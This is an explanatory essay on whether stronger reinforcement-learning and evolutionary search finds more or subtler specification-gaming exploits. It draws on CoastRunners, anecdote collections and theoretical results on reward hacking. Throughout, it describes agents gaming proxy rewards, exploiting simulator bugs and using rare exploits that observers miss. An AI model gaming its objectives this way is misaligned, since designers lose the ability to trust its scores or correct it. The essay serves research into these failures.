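# Did stronger search find more or subtler exploits in classical reinforcement learning and evolution?

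## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what the designer intended. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human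 players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course in the normal way.

The boat has become a standard illustration of the worry that machines will find more exploits as they get better at maximizing a score. This case alone can't show that, because the post doesn't name the algorithm, give the number of runs or report how a weaker agent did on the same game. A weaker agent might have finished the race, circled the same lagoon or crashed into a wall.

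### Two kinds of search

Most of the record from before large language models comes from reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, usually a game or a simulator. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. The agent acts almost randomly at first. Over a great many trials, the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

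Evolutionary search copies a population of candidate solutions, makes random changes to the copies, scores each one with a fitness function and lets the high scorers produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of evolving a gait for a legged robot, where the fitness function might be the distance each robot walks before it falls over. The algorithm compares only the total distances, so it doesn't need information about how much each step contributed.

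In both reinforcement learning and evolution, the score is the system's only information about what the designer wanted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes the proxy reward from the true reward. The proxy reward is the score that the system is trained or selected on. In evolution, this is the fitness. The true reward expresses what the designer wanted, and researchers use it only to judge the result. In CoastRunners, the points are the proxy reward, and the true reward would be something like finishing time or place.

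Designers mostly know that their proxies are imperfect, but they use them because agents often can't learn from the true objective. Dharna and colleagues describe this for NetHack, a dungeon game so hard to win that rewarding only wins provides no usable signal. Researchers therefore train on the in-game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters and made little progress towards the end of the game.

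### Two opposite expectations

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) stated the claim about stronger search clearly in a DeepMind blog post, *Specification gaming*. They wrote that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution quite different from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and so end up closer to what the designer wanted. They concluded that correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve.

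The claim has two parts. The first is that weak search cannot find some exploits, where an exploit is a particular behaviour by which a system games its objective. The second, stronger part is that a weak searcher that misses an exploit does better at what the designer intended than a stronger one that finds it. Krakovna and colleagues qualify both parts with "might". They had collected around 60 examples of gaming by then, but their post does not compare a better and a worse algorithm on the same task.

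Their leading example doesn't quite fit the claim. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues note that picking the block up and placing it is harder, so a mediocre learner could plausibly have found the flip too. Lehman and colleagues similarly write that in evolution, exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome.

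That observation leads to a rival expectation, that much of what people call gaming comes from weak search getting stuck in a local optimum, which is a behaviour that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose a simulated runner earns reward for forward speed. While its movements are still random, it falls forward, which earns more reward than standing still. The algorithm reinforces falling, then a lunge that makes the fall longer, then scraping along on its back. Running upright would earn far more, but every small step from scraping towards running earns less. The runner is failing to maximize its reward, though to an observer it seems to have found a clever exploit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports agents of this sort, which quickly found a loop of small rewards and spent the whole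 of training on it. Better search should help such agents find the behaviour that earns more.

Which expectation fits a given task depends on whether the exploit is easier or harder to find than the intended behaviour, and whether it earns more or less proxy reward. If the exploit is harder to find and earns more, Krakovna and colleagues should be right, because only strong search will reach it. If it is easier to find and earns less, strong search should move past it. If it is easier to find and earns more, weak and strong searchers both end up exploiting it, the strong one perhaps more skilfully. In CoastRunners the exploit earned more, since the lagoon yielded more points than the race, so there is no reason to expect a better optimizer of points to return to racing. It is unclear from the post how hard the lagoon was to find.

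### What makes a search stronger

Search strength is how thoroughly a method explores possible behaviours. People increase it in several ways, and there is no good reason to expect them all to affect gaming the same way.

The simplest way to strengthen a search is to run more evaluations, through longer training or more generations. This extends the progress a run is already making but does little for a run that is stuck. A larger population tries more variants at once, so one of them is more likely to find something rare. A policy network with more parameters can express behaviours that a smaller one can't, such as a response that depends on fine timing. A better algorithm may learn more from the same number of trials, for instance by identifying more accurately which earlier action led to a later reward.

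Better exploration means trying unfamiliar behaviour even when familiar behaviour earns reward. This is the obvious remedy for a local optimum, but many exploration methods add a bonus for novelty, which changes the reward as well as the search. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from Pokémon Red, where a bonus for screens unlike any seen before kept an agent near animated water and flowers in the starting town, where it would otherwise have had no reason to stay.

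Deeper planning lets an agent simulate longer sequences of actions before it acts. A planner that looks ten steps ahead cannot detect an exploit that lowers reward for fifty steps and makes up the loss on the fifty-first. If the planner uses a learned model of the game, though, it can also exploit errors in that model.

Finally, some agents train against adaptive opponents. Each improvement by one agent poses a new problem for the other, so the pressure to find new tricks doesn't ease as it would on a fixed task. But because the opponent is part of the environment, the environment gets harder as search gets stronger, which makes it difficult to measure the effect of search alone.

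### What "more gaming" can mean

The claim that stronger search produces more gaming could mean that it finds more distinct exploits, that a higher share of runs end in an exploit, that the loss of true reward is larger, or that the exploits are subtler. An exploit is subtle if it needs a rare, long or precise sequence of actions, or if it is hard to notice in the score or the behaviour.

In an invented example, a designer wants a clean floor and scores a simulated sweeping robot by the grams of dust that pass a sensor in its bin. The floor holds 100 grams. The designer runs a weak search ten times. In four runs, the robot sweeps as intended and removes 80 grams. In three, it tips out its bin and sweeps up the same heap over and over. In the other three, it bumps against the wall, which jolts the sensor into counting dust that isn't there. Both exploits score about 120 and leave 90 grams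 on the floor.

Now the designer runs a much stronger search, also ten times. In every run the robot learns to reverse exactly when dust crosses the sensor, so the sensor counts each gram twice. The robot removes 90 grams and scores 180.

| | Weaker search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct exploits | 2 | 1 |
| Runs that end in an exploit | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dust removed, average over runs | 38 grams | 90 grams |
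| Noticeable on video? | Yes | Hardly |

Gaming got worse in that it was subtler and occurred in a larger share of runs, but there were fewer exploits and the floor ended up in a better state. A small change in the story would reverse the result for the floor. If the sensor kept counting the same gram at every reversal, the robot would stay on one spot and rock back and forth. It would still use a single exploit in every run, but anyone watching the video would spot it.

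In the example as first told, an inspector who only watched the videos would catch all six exploits under weak search and probably none under strong search, and would report that the stronger method had cured the problem. Counting exploits depends on somebody noticing them and on deciding when two tricks are the same. Measuring the loss of true reward avoids both difficulties, but only if the designer has written the true reward in a form that a computer can evaluate, which nobody did for most of the famous cases.

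### Confounds, and a fair comparison

Even a well-chosen measure can rise for reasons unrelated to search. Stronger agents have usually come with richer environments, which contain more loopholes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, predicts that reward hacking will become more common "as agents and environments increase in complexity". The environment can matter a good deal. Dharna and colleagues think that with slightly different targets, or without the lagoon, the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. Better observation is another confound, because an agent with sharper sensors has more information even if it searches no harder. Pan and colleagues count observation as part of what they call optimization power, but they vary it separately from model size and training time, so its effect can be distinguished from theirs. Later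 exploits may also look more exotic simply because people have already removed the easy ones. In a StarCraft II benchmark that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents earned reward for damage to enemy shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, agents found a way to break the simulator. Finally, selective reporting affects nearly all the evidence, because an agent that games its reward in a dull way, or a strong one that just does the job, makes a poor story. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and they say that most results of this kind never reach print.

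A controlled comparison would change only search strength. The experimenter keeps the environment, proxy reward, observations and available actions the same, and patches nothing until the study is over. They vary one measure of search strength, such as the number of training steps or the population size, across several levels. They do many independent runs at each level, because identical learners can end up with different behaviours by chance. They define the true reward in advance and record both rewards for every run, including uneventful ones. People who don't know which level a run came from sort the final behaviours into exploits and legitimate attempts at the task, ideally using the simulator's internal state as well as video.

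Where feasible, it would also be worth training agents at each level directly on the true reward. An agent may get a low true reward because it is gaming the proxy or because it is incompetent, and weak agents are often incompetent. If an agent at the same level does well when trained on the true reward, incompetence probably doesn't explain the low score.

If Krakovna and colleagues are right about a task, proxy reward should rise with search strength while true reward falls, and the exploits that cause the fall should be absent from weaker runs. If the local-optimum account is right, exploits should be most common in weak runs and become rarer as both rewards rise. Both patterns could occur on one task. In the boat race, weak search might produce a boat that circles a poor loop near the start, moderate search one that races, and strong search one that finds the lagoon. A study that compared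 only two levels of search strength would show only one of these patterns, depending on which levels the experimenter chose.

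## What theory predicts when search gets stronger

### The chance of hitting a rare exploit

The simplest reason to expect more exploits from stronger search is that it runs more trials. If each trial independently has a chance p of producing a particular exploit, the chance that at least one of n trials produces it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, the chance is about 10 percent after 100,000 trials, 63 percent after a million and nearly 100 percent after ten million.

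Random search rarely finds exploits that need a long sequence of actions. In a game with four possible actions, random play produces a given sequence of ten about once in a million attempts, since 4^10 is 1,048,576. Each extra action makes the sequence four times rarer, so a sequence of twenty takes about a trillion attempts. A random search with ten times as many trials reaches sequences only one or two actions longer.

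The formula also applies to the intended behaviour, so it can support the expectation that stronger search ends in exploits more often or the expectation that it does so less often. Suppose a search keeps the highest-scoring behaviour it has found. The intended behaviour turns up once in a thousand trials, and a higher-scoring exploit turns up once in a million. After 10,000 trials, nearly every run has found the intended behaviour and only about 1 percent have found the exploit. After ten million, nearly every run ends in the exploit. If the two rates are swapped and the exploit scores less than the intended behaviour, about 99 percent of runs end in the exploit after 10,000 trials, and hardly any do after ten million.

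In real search, a learner's next attempt resembles the attempts that earned reward, so the trials aren't independent. This can make an exploit much easier or much harder to find than the formula suggests. If each correct action in the sequence of ten earned a little reward, the learner could learn them one at a time, at about four tries each, and have the whole sequence after some forty tries. If the opening actions reduced reward, the learner would take them less often, and its chance of finding the exploit would fall as training went on. A million further trials might then add almost nothing to the chance of finding it. Ten runs from different random starts are closer to independent than one run ten times as long.

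Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is not the best available, so improving the algorithm can change behaviour abruptly. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that researchers had studied widely before a better-tuned learner found a cartwheeling gait. The gait scored so far above earlier ones that it broke the simulator.

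### Selecting on an imperfect score

Finding an exploit matters only if the search then selects it, which depends on the errors in the score. Suppose a search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the candidate's true value plus an error. Let the true value and the error be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

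The best of 100 candidates then has an expected proxy score of about 3.55. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half, or about 1.77. For the best of 10,000, each contributes about 2.72. The gap between the score and the true value has grown by half, which gives the designer more reason to distrust the score, but the harder search was still worthwhile because the true value also rose.

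A larger error slows this improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error has three times the spread of the true value, the best of 100 has an expected true value of about 0.79, and the best of 10,000 about 1.22.

The shape of the error distribution matters more than the size of the error. In a hypothetical variant, the score is exactly right for all but one in a thousand candidates, which trigger a bug that adds 100 points regardless of their true value. The table gives the expected true value of the winner under each kind of score.

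| Candidates | Perfect score | Normal error | Rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Among 100 candidates, usually none has the bug, and selection works almost perfectly. Among 1,000, often just one has it, and that candidate wins however poor it is. Among a million, about a thousand have it. They all get the same 100 points, so true value again decides which of them wins. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would conclude that stronger search makes the results worse, while one who compared only the last two would conclude that it makes them better.

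True value recovers because the bug has a fixed size. It would never recover if there were always a rarer bug that added far more to the score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a result of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result applies when error is independent of true value and has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The error's tail must also be heavier than the true value's by a sufficient margin. Under these conditions, as the proxy score required of candidates rises, the expected true value of those that pass falls back to the average of all candidates. This happens because the proxy score is the sum of true value and error, and error is far more prone to extremes, so an enormous score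 almost always comes from an enormous error and an ordinary true value.

The result reverses if the error's tail is light enough. Kwa and colleagues show that the expected true value of the selected candidates then grows without limit as selection gets stronger, provided the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit. The normal example above is one such case. Even in the heavy-tailed case, extreme selection wastes the search but, under these assumptions, leaves the designer with a candidate that is on average no worse than a random draw.

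The independence assumption matters a great deal, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for mediocre ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The noise is normally distributed and averages zero at every true value. Yet the highest scores all go to mediocre candidates with large positive noise, so no amount of selection pushes the expected true value above 1.

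They also prove that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while departing arbitrarily little from ordinary behaviour, by a standard statistical measure. The result holds for tasks in which actions have fixed results, the reward depends only on the final state, and ordinary behaviour gives a heavy-tailed spread of rewards. Such a policy acts normally nearly all the time and very occasionally does something that earns a huge reward. An exploit worth a million points, used once in 100,000 episodes, adds ten points to the average, and someone who watched a few hundred episodes would almost certainly miss it. The theorem does not show that training finds such policies.

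It is still unclear how often scores have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined only two reward models, both built for training language models, and the tails looked mostly light. We can infer little from their result about game scores or physics simulators. Many Atari agents train on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1. Clipping limits the error at any single step, but an agent can still build up a large error by repeating a small gain thousands of times.

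### A score that leaves something out

Many bad scores are flawed because they omit something that matters, rather than because of random error. The points in CoastRunners accurately count targets hit but leave out progress round the course. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission. In the model, a human values all of the world's attributes, but the proxy covers only some. A constraint limits what is possible, so attributes compete for shared resources. A robot then gradually changes the world to push the proxy as high as it will go.

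If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

That outcome might still be acceptable if the lowest values are tolerable. The main theorem therefore also assumes that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds because of diminishing returns, where the more there is of an attribute, the less a further unit adds relative to the resources it takes. Then, for any level of human utility, however low, optimization eventually takes utility below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

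Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, leaving out diversity and well-being. Revenue is the easiest of the four to measure, and well-being is the hardest.

Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, because these were scarce. It peaks at 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The proxy can still grow, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14, lower than at the start. An optimizer too weak to get past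 5 units of each would have left the designer with higher utility.

Krakovna and colleagues expected this pattern, and the proof holds for any algorithm that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum. But the proof assumes that the attributes compete. If the robot can raise the proxy without affecting the omitted attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that proxy gains are real gains. They also show that a human who keeps revising the proxy can get steady improvement, provided that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. So a lack of decline is not evidence against the theorem when designers patch their scores as they go.

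### Whether any proxy is safe at every level of search

Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a search that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

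This no longer holds if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic nine times out of ten and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy is worth 0.9 both under the proxy and to the owner. The second is worth 0 under the proxy but 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The main theorem generalizes this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If every policy is available, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy are considered, which are the ones a strong search would find. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, there is always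 an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem requires only one misranked pair of policies, and search may never go from one to the other. They call the definition arguably too strict because it also counts behaviour that would serve the designer very well but scores badly on the proxy. They consider some of this behaviour very unlikely, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about simple behaviours of this kind, which could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy before further optimization lowers the true reward.

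### Where the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines the route that optimization takes. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. All possible policies then form a many-sided shape with flat walls, and every reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Optimizing a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction.

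As an example, someone is walking in a room. The proxy reward is the distance they go north, and the true reward is the distance they go in a direction 30 degrees east of north. On open floor they walk due north, and both rewards rise. When they reach a slanting wall, they can get further north only by sliding along it to the north-west. If the wall is at 45 degrees to the east-west line, each metre along it adds 0.71 to the proxy reward and 0.26 to the true reward. If the angle is 20 degrees, each metre still adds 0.34 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward.

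The true reward can turn down only when the angle between the two rewards is larger than the slant of the wall. A better proxy makes this less likely. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest route, so the walls become flatter as the walker goes on. They use this to explain why a decline becomes more likely under stronger optimization. A wall can also turn the walker in a direction where the true reward keeps rising.

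The geometry gives a stopping rule for a designer who knows only that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. The optimizer should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the gain on open floor, because going further would lower at least one of the possible true rewards. With θ at 30 degrees, the threshold in the room is 0.5, so the walker continues along the 45-degree wall and stops at the 20-degree one.

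Karwowski and colleagues tested how common declines are by generating many small artificial worlds: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and worlds with random transitions between states. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased optimization pressure in steps, from nearly random behaviour to the best possible policy for the proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases.

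This is close to a controlled comparison, because only the pressure changes, not the world or the proxy. But people don't draw reward functions at random, and blending them differently would have given a different percentage, so the figure can't be applied to real games. The declines were also mostly small. In follow-up experiments on random worlds, the fitted averages were around one to three percent of the range between the worst and best policies. More distant proxies brought larger declines. The number of states made no reliable difference, which is some evidence that a larger environment doesn't by itself produce more gaming, at least in worlds this simple.

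The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the type of world. It gave up this much because it is designed for the worst true reward function within the angle, and the actual one is usually less bad. The rule is no longer guaranteed to work if the designer underestimates the angle.

### Comparison with ordinary behaviour

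A decline from a peak can still leave a net gain. If the recommender had stopped at a total of 18, after passing 20, the designer would still have gained on the starting point of 16. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accounts for this by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

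In one case, Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under normal driving. When they trained a policy on average speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. The true reward was about −57,000, against −2,300 for the base policy. Weak training doesn't explain the failure, because a policy trained directly on the true reward reached about −900.

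The correlation broke down because the cars had entered situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. With r for the correlation between the rewards, and all gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, it reads:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows steeply as a policy spends more time in situations that are rare under the base policy. When the correlation is 0.8 and a policy visits only situations that make up half of the base policy's behaviour, in their usual proportions, D is 1 and the bound guarantees a true gain once the proxy gain exceeds 0.6. If those situations make up only 1 percent of the base policy's behaviour, D is 99 and the proxy gain must exceed about 6 for the same guarantee.

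Stronger search can reach rarer situations, so it more easily leaves the region where the bound offers any protection. Outside that region, the true reward may rise or fall, and the bound doesn't determine which. The same group used the bound to design a penalty for straying from the base policy's usual situations. In the traffic simulator, optimizing the proxy with the best version of this penalty brought the true reward to about −1,150, twice as good as the base policy, so the proxy was useful within limits.

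*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability. But whether a policy counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy. A boat that circles a lagoon is hacking compared with a human racer, but perhaps not compared with a boat that steers at random and also never finishes.

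### Planning further ahead

Planning further ahead strengthens search in a different way from running more trials, and two older lines of work suggest that it can do harm. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study agents that plan with a model of their environment. A shorter planning horizon can only make plans worse if the model is exact, but they show that when the agent has estimated the model from data, planning with a horizon shorter than the true one can produce a better policy.

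Model errors can build up over a long plan. If a model has a 99 percent chance of predicting each step correctly, and errors are independent, a ten-step plan has a 90 percent chance of unfolding as predicted, and a hundred-step plan has a 37 percent chance. A deeper planner also has many more plans to compare, and the best-looking plan may look best because of a mistake in the model. This resembles selection on an imperfect score, with the model's prediction as the proxy. But the reward is correct here, so the result doesn't show that deeper planning makes the effects of a bad reward worse.

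Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer can get better results from a limited agent by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) build on this idea with a method that adjusts such rewards while the agent is running.

Suppose an agent can look only three steps ahead, and the exit from a maze is twenty steps away. A reward for reaching the exit can't guide it from there. If the designer adds a point for every square the agent hasn't visited before, the agent keeps moving and may well stumble on the exit. A planner that looks a hundred steps ahead could find the exit without those points, but they may lead it to explore every side passage first. The added points are a good proxy for the weak planner, but the stronger one can game them. Sorg and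 colleagues make a claim about the best reward for an agent with given limits, and applying it to an agent whose planner improves goes beyond that claim. This extension suggests that a designer who upgrades an agent should also reconsider its reward.

In follow-up experiments, Karwowski and colleagues tested planning depth with an accurate model and a faulty reward, the combination that matters most here. They varied the discount factor, which sets how much an agent cares about later rewards. The fitted average decline in true reward grew from about 0.3 percent of the full range for the most short-sighted agents to about 1 percent for the most far-sighted. The effect was real but tiny in these worlds, with the discount factor accounting for only about 1 percent of the variation between cases.

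### From the theorems to the four outcomes

"More gaming" can mean four things, and most of the theory is about one of them, the loss of true reward. Heavy-tailed errors, omitted attributes and the geometry of policies can each make true reward rise and later fall, and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition adds a baseline for judging when it has fallen too far. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't concern any of the four, since it only establishes that a misranked pair of policies exists.

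Only the rare-exploit formula predicts how the number of exploits changes. It implies that a longer search will come across more of them, although a search that keeps only its best result will end with at most one. The formula can predict either a higher or a lower share of runs that end in an exploit, depending on whether the exploit or the intended behaviour is rarer and which scores higher. Theory covers subtlety the least. The formula applies to exploits that need long sequences, and Kwa and colleagues' result on rarely used exploits applies to some that are hard to notice.

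None of these results implies that gaming must always increase with search. Those that predict a decline in true reward depend on conditions that a given task may not meet. For instance, its errors may have light tails, or the designer may have left out nothing that competes with the score. A theorem about unlimited optimization also doesn't show how much search it takes to reach the decline, which might be far more than any real training run uses. And in the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Karwowski and colleagues, the optimizer always reaches or approaches the best possible proxy reward. These models therefore cannot represent an agent stuck in a local optimum, which is the case where stronger search should reduce gaming.

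## What the collected anecdotes record about search effort

Many of the best-known examples of specification gaming come from two collections, one on evolutionary search and another that also covers reinforcement learning. They are strong evidence that gaming happens easily, but much weaker evidence on whether it grows with search strength, because of how people gathered the cases and what they recorded about them.

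### How people gathered the cases

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists in digital evolution, the field that studies evolution inside computers. They received 90 and kept 32, and everyone behind a chosen anecdote became a co-author of the paper. The accounts therefore come from people who ran the experiments, but they include only stories that researchers volunteered and the organisers selected.

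Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind post, keeps the other collection as a public list. It had around 60 entries, taken from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions, when Krakovna and colleagues described it in 2020. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later, undated copy in a code repository, has 62. Most entries cite papers or project pages, but one relies on a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors, and another on a comment in an online forum.

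The two collections overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries in Krakovna's list cite Lehman and colleagues, and three more describe cases that Lehman and colleagues also report: two exploits in the Atari game Q\*bert and an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved. Krakovna's list includes Thompson's circuit as gaming, while Lehman and colleagues put it among the legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

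Of the 62 cases, 32 have sources dated 2017 to 2019, and only one has a later source. Contributions probably followed publicity rather than the amount of gaming, which would otherwise have had to surge as deep reinforcement learning spread and then almost stop. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". A source can also be much later than the event it describes. In a student competition in 1997, an evolved player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory while enlarging their boards, and crashed. The list dates this case to 2018, the year of Lehman and colleagues' paper.

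### What the sample leaves out

Neither collection includes the runs in which nothing odd happened, so nobody can calculate from them how often search ends in an exploit. For example, if 2 percent of 1,000 runs with a weak method ended in an exploit, and 40 percent of 50 runs with a strong method did, each method would produce 20 stories. A collector who received all 40 would see no difference between the methods, although the strong one led to exploits 20 times as often. If people recognised only half of the strong method's exploits, the weak method would seem more prone to them.

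In most of these stories, researchers noticed the exploit because something looked wrong. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn by experience which objects were food and which were poison. They were surprised that networks with almost no connections scored highly. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by ignoring the objects and reversing its most recent result. Marc Schoenauer and his colleagues used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. They were delighted with the high scores until an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept the layouts.

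An exploit that raised the score a little and looked natural would not have aroused suspicion, so the collections may be missing the cases that would support the claim that stronger search finds more or subtler exploits.

Information about effort is missing partly because of how researchers publish. Lehman and colleagues say these episodes rarely reach the literature because surprise is subjective, the episodes usually have little to do with the research question, and papers conventionally present only the final successful experiments. That convention leaves out the runs whose length and population size matter here. Some of the figures do exist elsewhere. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, mentions a population of several hundred creatures, which Lehman and colleagues leave out when they retell his experiments. Krakovna's list has no columns for training time, population size or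 number of runs, and none of its 62 descriptions includes such a figure.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often evolution surprises researchers. This would give a rough frequency, though only of the surprises people noticed. To help answer whether stronger search finds more or subtler exploits, the survey would also have to record how long each search ran and how many times the researchers repeated it.

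### How soon the exploits appeared

A few of the anecdotes contain hints about timing. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable so that the plane stops quickly but without dangerous force. Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but almost perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force value was too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator then registered no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot, and gave the controller a perfect score.

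Here the exploit was easier to find than smooth braking and scored at least as well, so weak and strong search should both converge on it. The speed of the result also helped make Feldt suspicious. If perfect scores had taken as many generations as he expected, they would have looked like success. Exploits that take a long time to find may therefore be more likely to escape notice, and the collections would then overrepresent those that need little search.

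Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures also evolved easy exploits. Sims evolved their bodies and controllers together and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

Falling is easy to find because each mutation that lengthens the body raises the score, and the creature needs no coordinated limbs. A pole that topples about its base moves its midpoint sideways by half its height. If the score follows the midpoint, a pole two metres tall averages 0.1 metres per second over ten seconds, and a pole ten metres tall averages 0.5. Walking raises the score only once several parts move in the right order. A longer search might have moved on from falling to fast walking, which would make falling only a local optimum. Sims didn't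 test this, and instead let each creature settle before scoring began so that falling added nothing to the score.

Sims's swimming creatures exploited a less obvious flaw in the simulator, which calculated motion in small time steps by Euler's method. This method treats speed and force as constant within each step, which works well for slow motion, but errors can build up when something moves fast. For a weight on a spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy at every step by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains about 1 percent in energy over a hundred steps. If it oscillates ten times as fast, it gains about 170 percent over the same hundred steps. The creatures used this kind of error to swim at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

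Few designers would foresee that a simulated swimmer could gain speed by twitching, but a search can reach this exploit through small improvements if each slightly faster twitch makes the swimmer slightly faster. The twitching is also easy to see on video. An exploit with an obscure cause therefore may not require strong search.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar experience when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between time steps. The physics engine pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The exploit required a simpler body than the intended behaviour did.

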